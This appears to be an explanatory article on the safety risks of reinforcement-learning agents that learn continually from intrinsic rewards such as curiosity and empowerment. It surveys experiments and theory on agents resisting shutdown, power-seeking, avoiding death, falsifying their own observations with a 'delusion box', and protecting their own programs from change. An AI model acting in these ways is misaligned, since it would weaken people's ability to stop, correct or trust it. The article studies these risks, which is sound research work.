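# Safety risks of agents that learn continually from intrinsic motivation, without external reward

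## What it means for an agent to learn without external reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score called the reward. Usually the reward measures progress on a task, such as points in a video game or parcels delivered on time. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also built programs that compute the score themselves, for example from how surprising the last observation was or how much effect their own actions have. The field calls this intrinsic motivation, a term from psychology for doing something for its own sake. Some of these programs also keep learning for as long as they run. The safety concern is that nobody can predict what such a program will end up doing, or whether people will still be able to stop it.

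### Agents, policies and rewards

For a robot that cleans a house, the control program is the *agent*, and the house and the robot's body together are the *environment*. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, how much charge it has, which doors are open, and where the dust lies. An *action* is something the agent can do, such as rolling forward or docking at the charger. The *policy* gives each action a probability in each state. *Transition probabilities* give the chance that an action taken in one state leads to another. For example, rolling forward nearly always moves the robot forward on a bare floor, but on a thick rug it might leave the robot stuck one time in ten.

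Real robots never see the full state, so *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent more generally as any function that takes the whole history of actions and observations and returns probabilities for the next action. Under this definition, an agent is the same thing as a policy.

Learning changes the policy to increase the expected total of future rewards. Most designers shrink later rewards by a *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, so the total is R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for about half a percent of the same reward now. With γ at 0.99, it counts for about 60 percent. The *horizon* is how far ahead rewards still make a difference. A designer can fix it at a number of steps or use the discount factor to set it at roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is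 0.99.

An *absorbing state* is one that the agent can never leave. The robot reaches one if it falls down the cellar stairs and breaks, or if its owner switches it off for good. Being switched off overnight doesn't count, because the robot will run again in the morning. The designer's formula assigns a total reward, often zero, to being in an absorbing state, and whether an agent avoids shutdown can depend on that number.

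### External and intrinsic reward

The owner could reward the robot for the dust it collects. This would be an *external reward*, a score the agent receives from a task, a user or the environment for what it achieves. But Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* that the designer of a vacuum robot could reward the weight of the dust, its volume, energy efficiency or some mixture of these, and that the task of vacuuming doesn't determine which to choose.

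An *intrinsic reward* is a score that the agent computes from its own learning, control or internal state. A designer chooses the formula and its constants, so the agent does not choose its own purposes. The agent still receives a reward at every step and learns to get more of it, but it has no specified task.

Where a reward is computed is a poor guide to whether it is intrinsic or external. Abel and colleagues leave open whether the agent contains the reward function or receives the reward as a number in each observation, and their mathematics is the same either way. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues offer a sharper test. They call a reward intrinsic if it depends on the policy or on the transition probabilities, so that it can change as the policy improves or as the agent learns how its environment works. They call any fixed function of state and action extrinsic, their word for external.

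Suppose, for instance, that the robot gets a larger reward for an action the less likely its policy was to select it. On Monday it turns left at the kitchen table nine times out of ten, so it gets a large reward for turning right. By Friday it turns right half the time and gets a much smaller reward for the same turn, whereas a reward for collecting a gram of dust would have been the same on both days.

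A reward based on battery charge is harder to classify. Suppose the designer sets a target of 60 percent and subtracts one point from the robot's score for each percentage point the charge is away from it. This reward is extrinsic by the test of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, though most people would probably call it intrinsic because the robot reads its own battery and has no task. Charge is part of the state, the target is fixed, and a reading of 45 percent lowers the score by 15 points whether the robot is new or a year old. Other writers on artificial curiosity draw the line in much the same place, and their standard example of an extrinsic motive is the search for food. A small change to the formula would make the reward intrinsic. If the designer instead rewards the robot for its own estimated chance of keeping the charge in range over the next day, the score depends on the policy and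 on what happens in the house, and it changes as the robot learns.

The narrow test matters for safety because it separates rewards whose targets a designer can write down in advance, such as a battery level, from rewards that change as the agent learns. But like a curious robot, a robot with a fixed battery target has no task to finish and no user whose approval it needs, and a person who blocks its way to the charger lowers its score. For questions about power and shutdown, it therefore makes sense to count fixed set points as intrinsic too, even though their targets are easier to predict.

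Researchers have proposed many intrinsic objectives, and four kinds bear most directly on safety:

- Under *curiosity*, the agent earns reward for novelty, for errors in its own predictions, or for information gain, which is how much an observation changes its beliefs about how its world works.
- Under *empowerment*, it earns reward for being where its actions can reliably bring about many different outcomes; the related objective of *path occupancy*, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose, rewards keeping future actions and states as varied as possible.
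- Under a *homeostatic objective*, it earns reward for keeping internal variables, such as battery charge, near set points.
- Under *self-preservation*, when a designer makes that the objective, it earns reward for continuing to operate.

### Learning that never stops

Abel and colleagues define continual reinforcement learning as the setting in which the best agents never stop learning. They contrast this with Go, where an agent can stop learning once it has mastered the game.

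A formal definition of continual learning starts from a set of fixed behaviours, called a basis. For an agent built on a neural network, the basis could be every possible setting of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A learning rule then selects a setting after each new experience. The agent has stopped learning if, after some history that could occur, it acts exactly like one member of the basis from then on. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) restates the definition by describing a continual learner as an agent that never settles permanently on one of these behaviours.

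An agent learns continually if it keeps updating from experience, however long its task lasts. A robot that cleans the same house for ten years with a frozen policy learns nothing from the work, whereas one that adjusts its weights after every room is learning continually, even if it operates for less than a month.

Whether writing to memory files counts as learning is more contentious. Many agents built on language models keep the model's weights fixed and write notes that they can look up later. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) call this continual learning in *Learning on the Job*, and give results to support the name. After each conversation with a simulated bank customer, their agent was told only whether it had succeeded, and it wrote itself a lesson. Its success rate was 1.6 times that of the same agent without a memory, and 2.6 times when it also received the correct solution after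 a failure. All three work for The Memory Company, whose memory system they tested. A survey, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), similarly describes external memory as continual learning "at the system level".

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, rejects the description of assistants that remember their users as continual learners. "Their weights never change," he said when asked about them in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) compares such an agent to someone who writes a lesson in a diary. The written lesson helps only when the person looks it up and the new situation resembles the old one, whereas an absorbed lesson is available everywhere.

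The formal definition does not settle this dispute, because Abel and colleagues prove that any agent fits infinitely many choices of basis. If the basis pairs the frozen model with every possible notes file, the agent switches to a different member of the basis whenever a note changes what it does, and it may never stop switching. If the basis contains whole procedures, including note-taking, the same agent is a single fixed member.

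*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested several systems on a stream of 200 puzzles that used 25 different rules for turning one grid into another. Systems lost points for wrong answers and for requesting worked examples. The researchers then froze each system and tested it on 100 new rules. A small model that had updated its weights during the stream lost 29 percent fewer points on these rules than the same model without any learning. Keeping notes helped little or not at all on the new rules, even when a stronger model wrote them. Notes could help much more on rules from the stream, where the stronger model lost 74 percent fewer points when given expert instructions to store and reuse a program for each rule.

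An important limit of this result is that the small model improved by imitating the stronger model's replies. Lenton and colleagues also tried policy-gradient training, which adjusts weights directly towards higher reward, and training the model on its own outputs, but neither worked. The experiment therefore shows that changing weights can carry a skill to new problems, but leaves open whether an agent could achieve this without a stronger model to imitate.

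A change in an agent's weights is much harder to inspect than a notes file, which people can read and correct by deleting a line. A weight change can also alter behaviour in situations unlike the one that caused it. Continual learning in the stricter sense, where the policy itself keeps changing during use and is never frozen, is therefore more demanding for safety. Some agents are borderline cases, such as Eko, the language-model agent in *Is this machine playing?* (2026), which receives no tasks or rewards but learns entirely through notes that a person can edit.

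### How much autonomy, and what for

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, rank machines by how much of their behaviour people fix at design time. The household examples below are illustrations of their levels.

| Level | What people fix | The household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Automation, without autonomy | Every response, through strict rules | Follows the same route each day |
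| Assigned task | The goal and the reward signal | Finds its own way to collect the most dust |
| Own sub-goals | The final task | Teaches itself to open doors because that helps it clean |
| Open-ended learning | The general aim of learning as much as possible | Practises opening, stacking and carrying with no job in view |

Intrinsically motivated robots that learn throughout their lives belong in the bottom row. Signals such as novelty, surprise or improving competence lead the robot to new goals, which it then practises reaching. Van Lier and colleagues distinguish this from full, human autonomy, which would include setting one's own final goals. They say that kind of autonomy is not at issue. They also admit that the bottom row is far from what industry needs, since companies mostly build robots for a specific purpose.

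One reason to build such agents is to have skills ready before anyone knows the task. FIAS's *GOAL-Robots* describes an earlier research project's plan for robots to set their own learning goals and practise before users bring them tasks. Another reason is that designers cannot specify every environment. Van Lier and colleagues argue that open-ended learning helps when a task is underspecified or the surroundings are unknown or changing. Sutton argues more broadly in the Sequoia Capital podcast that, because the world is so much more complex than any agent, an agent's knowledge will always be a rough approximation, and the agent has to keep adjusting it to the part of the world it is in.

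Human feedback is also scarce. In the same conversation, Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Someone would have to work out what good training data for this looks like before engineers could produce any, while a drone that learned from its own flights would not have to wait. This is a good argument for learning from experience, but it does not by itself favour intrinsic reward, because a person chose the drone's goal. An agent can compute intrinsic reward at every step without anyone watching, but then nobody may be checking whether the behaviour it produces is useful.

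The European project PILLAR-Robots, which produced *Acceptable Misalignment*, combines intrinsic motivation with lifelong learning. *PILLAR-Robots*, a page from partner institute ISTC-CNR, describes robots that set their own goals in domains their designers did not know about, while still doing what users and designers want. The project was scheduled to run from October 2022 to September 2026. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, it had started real-world testing by March 2025, with demonstrators planned for farming and food, educational entertainment, and industry and retail.

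Oak Lab, which Sutton and Javed founded in Toronto, is a more ambitious effort on continual learning (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*). The abstract of Sutton's earlier talk on the underlying design, NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, describes an agent that sets its own subtasks and learns continually in every component. This is a reinforcement-learning design that the abstract does not call reward-free, and an agent that invents its own subtasks can still pursue an external reward.

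### Power-seeking and resisting intervention

Here, both terms refer only to behaviour that an observer could record. They can suggest ambition or fear, but they do not imply that the agent has feelings or wishes.

*Power-seeking* is gaining or keeping control over resources, options or people beyond what the agent was given. A robot that learns to open the garage door has gained an option, but this is not power-seeking if its owner had given it access to the garage. It is power-seeking if the garage was off limits, or if the robot takes over a charger that belongs to another machine. Empowerment, by contrast, is a quantity defined by a formula, and mathematics and experiments are needed to determine whether maximising it produces power-seeking.

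An agent *resists intervention* when it acts so that people are less able to stop, correct or retrain it. The robot might slip under the bed when its owner reaches for the switch, or block a software update. A single occasion proves little, since the robot may be under the bed because there is dust there. A tester can run the same robot many times, with and without someone approaching the switch, and see whether it moves out of reach more often when someone does. That comparison would miss a robot that is nearly always out of reach, so the tester also needs to count how often the switch works. Van Lier and colleagues similarly require that, in the setting where people use such a robot, human intervention remains effective and people can shut the system down or return it to a safe state.

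## Curiosity: reward for surprise, novelty and information

What a robot earns reward for partly determines whether it stays within reach of its off switch. A curious robot earns reward for encountering something new. Researchers have defined "new" with several formulas, and robots using different formulas would behave quite differently in a house with a television.

### Three ways to measure what is new

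The simplest formula rewards *prediction error*. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used a neural network, φ, to condense each screen image x into a list of numbers called features. A second network, the forward model, took the current image and the agent's action a and predicted the features of the next image. The reward was the negative logarithm of the probability that the forward model had given to the features that actually appeared:

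reward = −log p(φ(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ, aₜ)

This quantity is the *surprisal*. With logarithms to base 2, an outcome with a predicted probability of one half gives a reward of 1 bit, and one with a predicted probability of 1 in 1,024 gives 10 bits. In practice, the forward model made a single best guess, and the reward was the squared distance between the guess and the outcome. Apart from constants, this equals the surprisal if the guess is treated as the mean of a bell curve of fixed width.

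The choice of features matters a good deal. Agents that predicted raw pixels did badly in every environment, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the errors. Features from an untrained network with random weights worked surprisingly well. Burda and colleagues also tried *inverse dynamics features*, which come from training φ to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it. These features should capture what the agent can affect and leave out the rest, such as leaves blowing past a window.

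A reward for *novelty* depends only on how unfamiliar an observation is. Where there are few possible states, a program can count visits and pay, say, 1/√n on the nth visit. A camera almost never records exactly the same image twice, however, so every count would stay at one. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the count with a pair of neural networks:

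1. Before the agent starts, create a target network with random weights and never change them. It turns any observation into a list of arbitrary numbers.
2. Create a second network, the predictor, whose job is to reproduce the target's output.
3. At each step, feed the new observation to both networks and pay the agent the squared difference between their outputs.
4. Keep training the predictor on what the agent has observed, so that the difference shrinks for familiar observations and stays large for unfamiliar ones.

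To check that the difference tracks familiarity, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros, with a varying number of examples of one other digit. The more examples of that digit they included, the smaller the predictor's error on new images of it.

*Information gain* requires the agent to hold explicit beliefs, in the form of a probability for each hypothesis θ about how its world works. After each observation the agent updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. Its reward is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones, a standard measure of how far probabilities have moved:

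reward = Σ p(θ after) × log [p(θ after) / p(θ before)]

Suppose the household robot thinks the pantry door is equally likely to be locked or stiff. It pushes, the door gives a little, and its probability for "stiff" rises to 90 percent. The reward is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. Once the robot is certain about the door, further pushes earn no reward.

*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for an agent whose predictions follow exactly from its beliefs, expected surprisal equals expected information gain plus the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew all the rules. An agent tossing a coin it knows to be fair therefore earns 1 bit of surprisal on every toss but no information gain.

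### The noisy television

The standard test case is a television showing static. Nobody can predict the next frame, so an agent rewarded for prediction error keeps earning reward for as long as it watches. An agent rewarded for ideal information gain earns a little reward while it learns that the static is random, and then gets no more for watching.

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) compared agents with different intrinsic rewards in a small simulated maze that contained a source of noise. Two agents rewarded for improbable observations got stuck on the noise and did not explore, while an agent rewarded for information gain explored normally.

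Burda and colleagues tested how a television affects a curious agent in a 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received an external reward of 1 for reaching it. With only this reward, the agent never found the goal. When the researchers added a reward for prediction error, it typically learned to get there every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning became much slower, although some agents reached the goal consistently after long training. The external reward may have helped these agents leave the television, so the test probably understates how strongly it would distract an agent driven only by curiosity.

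Inverse dynamics features did not solve the problem. They are meant to filter out what the agent can't affect, but the agent could affect the randomness with the remote control. A household robot could have the same problem with a light switch on a faulty circuit, or with a cat that runs in a different direction each time the robot approaches.

Randomness in an agent's controls can also trap it. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, researchers often make the game repeat the player's previous action at random, so that agents can't memorise a winning sequence. In their random network distillation paper, Burda and colleagues found that an agent rewarded for prediction error ended up going back and forth between two rooms, because it could never predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary. Its mean score was 400, compared with 8,152 for an agent using random network distillation.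 Both agents also received the game's score as external reward.

Random network distillation avoids this trap because the predictor only has to reproduce the target's output for the current observation, not forecast what happens next. That output is always the same for the same observation, so both rooms soon become familiar, whichever one the agent lands in. The protection is weaker against a screen that shows a new picture every time, since each picture is unfamiliar.

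Another approach is to estimate the noise and subtract it. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent whose forward model predicts both the next observation and how much that observation is likely to vary. The expected variation is subtracted from the agent's reward. In grid worlds of four and six rooms, this agent explored about as well as one rewarded for plain prediction error. When the researchers added a television that the agent could control, only the noise-subtracting agent still explored much of the space. They chose this indirect method because there was no practical way to measure an agent's reducible uncertainty directly when its observations were as rich as images.

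Sequence models, which include language models, may offer a shortcut because they can learn the rules of a new situation from examples in their input, without any change to their weights. Elmoznino and colleagues trained small sequence models to do this and used their predictions to compute curiosity rewards for a separate agent. One task was Mastermind, in which a player guesses a hidden code of coloured pegs. In the ordinary game, an agent trained on surprisal did nearly as well as one trained directly on the task. When the researchers made feedback unreliable for guesses that used one particular colour, the surprisal agent did worse than random guessing. Agents did well in both versions when their reward measured how much an observation improved the model's predictions. Tests with a noisy mathematical function and a potion-mixing game gave similar results.

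These tasks were unusually convenient because the result of each guess or experiment did not depend on the state left by the previous one. In most environments it does, as when a robot goes through a door and takes its next action in a different room. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that in such environments, no reward computed from a finite number of the model's predictions is guaranteed to equal information gain on average. They add that large pretrained models often have poorly calibrated probabilities, and that a model trained on randomly collected data gets worse at predicting the data a curious agent seeks out. An agent built on a language model could therefore keep earning reward from its model's mistakes, even if its reward formula ignores noise in theory. A later section covers language models that train on rewards they generate themselves.

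### Playing without a score

In 2018 it was still unclear how an agent would behave if curiosity were its only reward. Burda and colleagues tested this in 54 simulated environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two mazes, a juggling task and a four-legged robot called Ant. For the main experiments, they removed the external reward and used the game score only to measure what the agents had learned.

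Agents with inverse dynamics features scored higher than random play in 75 percent of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70 percent. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The Ant agent learned something like walking. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that the emulator malfunctioned and cycled through background colours.

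Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity did well in games because game designers reward players for reaching new places. In games where seeking novelty did not raise the score, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than random play. Houses, and most other places where people would want a robot, are not designed so that seeking novelty leads to useful behavior.

The most interesting result for safety is that the agents learned to avoid dying. In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a wall of bricks, and each hit leaves a more complicated pattern. Losing the last life restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well, so staying alive earns more curiosity reward than starting again.

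This finding would mean little if the agents had received the usual end-of-game signal, which makes the learning algorithm count everything after death as worth zero. Suppose an agent can expect 100 points of future curiosity reward if it survives and 60 if it restarts. With the signal, the agent appears to lose all 100 points by dying, rather than 40, so any agent with a positive reward learns to survive, however interesting the restart is. Burda and colleagues point out that giving an agent 1 point for every step it stays alive is enough to get a high score in Breakout. An agent with negative rewards would instead try to end the game as soon as possible.

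Without the end signal, an agent that dies loses the difference between the 100 points it would get by staying alive and the 60 it gets after restarting. Burda and colleagues describe death in this case as one more transition, "to be avoided only if it is boring". If the restart were worth 120 points, the agent would do better to die. The experiments therefore show that curiosity alone can produce behaviour that protects the agent, but only because death led somewhere familiar. None of these games contains an absorbing state like the bottom of the cellar stairs, where the agent never restarts. The experiments also don't show whether a curious agent would disable a stop button, because nobody tried to switch the agent off.

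Removing the end signal can also make an agent bolder. In the random network distillation paper, Burda and colleagues trained agents to play Montezuma's Revenge with curiosity as their only reward, and compared those that received the signal with those that didn't. The agents without it found more rooms, and one run found 21. The researchers compare this to a player deciding whether to attempt a difficult jump to reach a suspected secret room. The attempt may be worthwhile if failing only means replaying the beginning, but a player who treats "game over" as the end of everything will be too cautious to try.

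Danger can be a source of reward. When Burda and colleagues plotted the novelty reward over one game, many of the peaks came when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. Once an agent had collected all the points it knew how to get reliably, it often kept interacting with things that could kill it, which they called "dancing with skulls". It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, went in and out between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!, another game. They tentatively suggest that dangerous situations stay novel for longer because they are hard to get into and survive, so the agent has little experience of them.

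This observation is suggestive but weaker evidence than the scores, because the researchers did not count how often it happened or compare it with agents that had no novelty reward. The agent also received external reward, though it began dancing when it could no longer reliably collect more points. A household robot with the same reward might linger at the top of the cellar stairs for the same reason.

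### Knowledge-seeking agents and the delusion box

Game-playing agents are limited by their networks and their training, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to how far more capable agents would behave. Another line of theory starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to simpler programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but researchers can prove theorems about it.

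In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau proposed replacing AIXI's external reward with the goal of exploring the whole world as well as possible. One early version of this agent scores higher the less probable its history of observations was under its own beliefs. In a world without randomness, this is a good measure of knowledge because an improbable observation rules out many of the environments the agent had thought possible.

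The early version has the television problem in random environments. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, explain that an observation can be improbable because the agent doesn't know which environment it is in or because the environment is noisy, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. To address this problem, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, rewarded information gain instead. They showed that the resulting agent does not mistake noise for information and learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. It also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, where it would lose the chance to learn about everything outside.

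A capable agent might find an easier way to get a high score, which is to falsify its own observations. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a *delusion box* that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. The agent can program the box to turn whatever comes in from the world into anything it likes. They considered four ideal agents that differ in what they score:

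| Agent | What raises its score | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward contained in its observations | Sets the reward to its maximum permanently |
| Goal-seeker | Observations that match a goal | Produces the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeker | Correct predictions of its observations | Produces a series that is easy to predict |
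| Knowledge-seeker | Observations that rule out possible environments | Mostly leaves the box alone |

Let P be the reinforcement learner's probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward, from 0 to 1, that it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Its expected reward from using the box is at least P, because the box gives a reward of 1 if it exists. Its expected reward from not using the box is at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is one half, that threshold is two thirds, and an agent that explores a world with a box in it will eventually become that confident.

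The knowledge-seeker is different because it writes the box's program itself. Once it knows that the box exists, it can't learn anything about the outside world from the made-up observations, and they block the real observations it could learn from. It might use the box occasionally, for instance to learn how the box works, but constant use would stop it from learning.

Ring and Orseau present these as arguments rather than full proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeker covers only a version that already knows the true environment, though they expect a learning agent to behave the same way. The argument also relies on the early scoring rule, which treats noise as knowledge. If the box could generate truly random numbers, an agent scored this way would have a reason to use it, much as the agent in the maze could use its remote control to surprise itself. An agent rewarded for information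 gain would not.

In a simulation by Aslanides, a reinforcement learner searching a maze for reward explored normally until its six-step planning horizon reached a tile that would make all its future observations maximally rewarding. It then went straight to the tile and did nothing useful after that.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed another possible defence besides curiosity, in which the agent scores the state of the world according to its learned model instead of scoring its raw observations. An agent that looks after a dog would then gain nothing by showing itself pictures of a happy dog. Hibbard demonstrated this with two small examples. The method requires the designer to know enough about the world in advance to specify what the agent should look for in its model.

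Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's program, so that the agent could in effect die. Under some simplifying conditions, a reinforcement learner with a delusion box then behaves optimally by acting like an agent whose only aim is to keep its program intact. Its reward is already at the maximum, and only a change to the agent can lower it. A knowledge-seeker also has a reason to protect its program, because it can't investigate anything intelligently without it. But this self-preservation is instrumental, since survival by itself brings no reward. Resistance to self-deception is therefore an advantage of curiosity, but it does not make a curious agent indifferent to being changed.

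### An agent that tries everything

An agent can easily avoid a trap if it knows where the trap is, but it is harder to learn which actions are dangerous without trying them. Much of reinforcement-learning theory sets this problem aside by assuming *ergodicity*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, so every mistake is reversible.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped that assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They studied agents that are *asymptotically optimal* in every computable environment, meaning that their expected reward eventually approaches the best possible from their current position. This is a fairly weak requirement, since an agent stuck in a pit counts as optimal if nothing it could do would get it out.

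The theorem needs one assumption about the real environment, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven": the agent, whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, can never reach a situation where it gets nearly the maximum reward from then on. The theorem states that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, there are no more recurring, recognisable situations in which a fixed plan would give the agent at least some minimum chance of causing it.

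The first step of the proof is to show that the agent must try everything again and again. Suppose the household robot has visited the edge of the cellar stairs nine times and never does so again. There is a computable environment that looks exactly like the real house until the tenth visit, after which all rewards are maximal forever. Nothing in the robot's experience rules this environment out. A robot that never makes the tenth visit would be far from optimal there, so it could not be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, as the proof assumes. The same reasoning applies to every later visit and to any other plan the robot could repeat.

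If each visit carries at least a 1 percent chance of a fall, the robot has at most about a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 visits and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000. Over unlimited visits, the chance falls to zero. The robot can avoid an eventual fall only if the stairs stop being accessible, for example because it has lost its wheels. When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer reach it "incapacitated", because they argue that an advanced agent able to act freely in the real world would always have some way of destroying itself. The word may be too strong for a robot whose owner has only put a gate across the stairs.

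Several things limit what the theorem means for real curious agents. It concerns agents that maximise reward from their environment and explore only to get more of it, so it does not directly cover an agent whose sole objective is curiosity. It describes behaviour over infinite time and does not estimate how soon a disaster would happen. The destruction is an accident of exploration, and the agent does not seek it out. The theorem also does not apply to agents that are not asymptotically optimal. AIXI is one such agent, because it may decide at some point that further exploration is not worth the risk. A trained neural network is also unlikely to be optimal in every computable environment.

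The theorem shows that telling an agent to explore until it is sure it has missed nothing is dangerous wherever some mistakes are permanent. This applies to curiosity-driven exploration too. Two of the known asymptotically optimal agents, BayesExp and Inq, explore by choosing the actions with the highest expected information gain.

As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person. Mentee usually takes the action that it expects to earn the most reward. At each step, however, it may let the mentor choose instead. The probability of this rises with how much Mentee expects to learn from watching, both about how the world works and about how the mentor behaves.

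Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero over time, and that Mentee's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. Mentee asks less over time because it starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, and to keep asking at a steady rate it would have to gain infinite information. By the time it stops asking, it can predict how much reward following the mentor would bring, and would notice if its own plan brought less.

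Mentee was tested in 20 runs on a grid of 100 squares. About a fifth of the squares were traps, and an agent that entered one lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. BayesExp, Inq and a third asymptotically optimal agent explored until they fell into traps. Mentee did better than all of them and better than its mentor, while handing only about 7 percent of its steps to the mentor.

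The guarantee covers only Mentee's exploration. Mentee could still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalises wrongly from what it has seen. The guarantee also depends on a mentor who can be trusted to avoid disasters, and on ideal Bayesian reasoning that real systems can only approximate.

It would be easier to train a model of the mentor and penalise the agent for straying too far from what the model would do. Developers of language models use a similar penalty to keep a model close to an earlier version of itself during reinforcement learning. *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that this penalty is unreliable for an advanced agent when the model is a Bayesian predictor of the mentor. In the paper's experiments, fine-tuning a language model with reinforcement learning gave some evidence that the problem could matter in practice. Replacing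 the mentor with a model of the mentor may therefore lose much of the safety that Mentee was designed to provide.

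## Empowerment and path occupancy: reward for keeping options open

A robot rewarded for *empowerment* keeps earning reward for as long as it stays where it could use a door, even if it never does, whereas a curious robot stops earning reward from the door once it has learned how the door works. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced this measure of empowerment in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani explain in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) that the different things people and animals pursue, such as money, good health and the leadership of a gang, all seem to give them control over their surroundings.

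### Measuring options in bits

The definition treats an agent's actions as a message and its later observation as what arrives at the other end of the line. The *channel capacity* of a telephone line is the most information it can carry reliably. Empowerment is the capacity of the line that runs from the agent's actions, through the world, to its own sensors. For a sequence of actions A that starts in state s, and the observation S′ that follows the last of them:

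empowerment(s) = max over p(A) of [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

H is *entropy*, the average surprisal of an uncertain outcome. It is 0 when the outcome is certain and 2 bits when four outcomes are equally likely. The first term is large when the agent could end up in many different situations, and the second subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if we knew the actions. The difference is the *mutual information* between actions and outcome. "Max" means using the action probabilities, p(A), that make this difference largest.

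Suppose the household robot stands in the middle of an empty floor and can roll one step north, east, south or west. The four moves reliably lead to four different places, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In the north-west corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave it where it is, so there are only three outcomes. Its empowerment there is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, the maximum it can reach by choosing moves so that the three outcomes are equally likely. Choosing the four moves equally often would give only 1.5 bits, because the robot would stay put half the time. In a crate its own size, no move changes anything and its empowerment is 0.

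Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose the floor is slippery, and one move in five goes in a random direction. The robot then reaches the intended place 85 percent of the time and each of the other three 5 percent of the time. This leaves about 0.85 bits of uncertainty, so its empowerment is about 1.15 bits. If every move went in a random direction, its empowerment would be 0, even though it would move around as much as before. A robot rewarded for empowerment therefore gains nothing from watching television static, which it cannot control, whereas some robots rewarded for curiosity get stuck watching it.

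Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, calculated three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi that collects a passenger at one of four stops on a small grid and delivers them to another. The values ranged from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits and were generally low in the corners. A stop gained empowerment when a passenger was waiting there, or when the passenger in the taxi wanted to go there, because the pick-up or drop-off action then had an effect. These gains matched the steps of the taxi's job, even though nobody had defined a job. But part of the gain at the destination arose because the simulation moved the taxi back to the centre after each delivery, and empowerment counts any distinguishable outcome, whether or not it is useful.

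### Having options, using them, and whose they are

Empowerment scores a state and does not predict what the agent will do there. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calls the best action distribution only "a device for scoring the state". *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) compares being in control with exerting control. A hiker who stays on a mountain top with many trails leading down has high *potential empowerment*, the quantity defined above. An agent that maximises this quantity would climb to the top and stay there. *Effective empowerment* measures how much control a particular set of behaviours exerts, such as walking down a different trail each time.

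The same formula can measure a person's options. *Goal Revelation* takes the person's actions as the message and averages over what the robot might do, so the person's empowerment depends on how the robot behaves.

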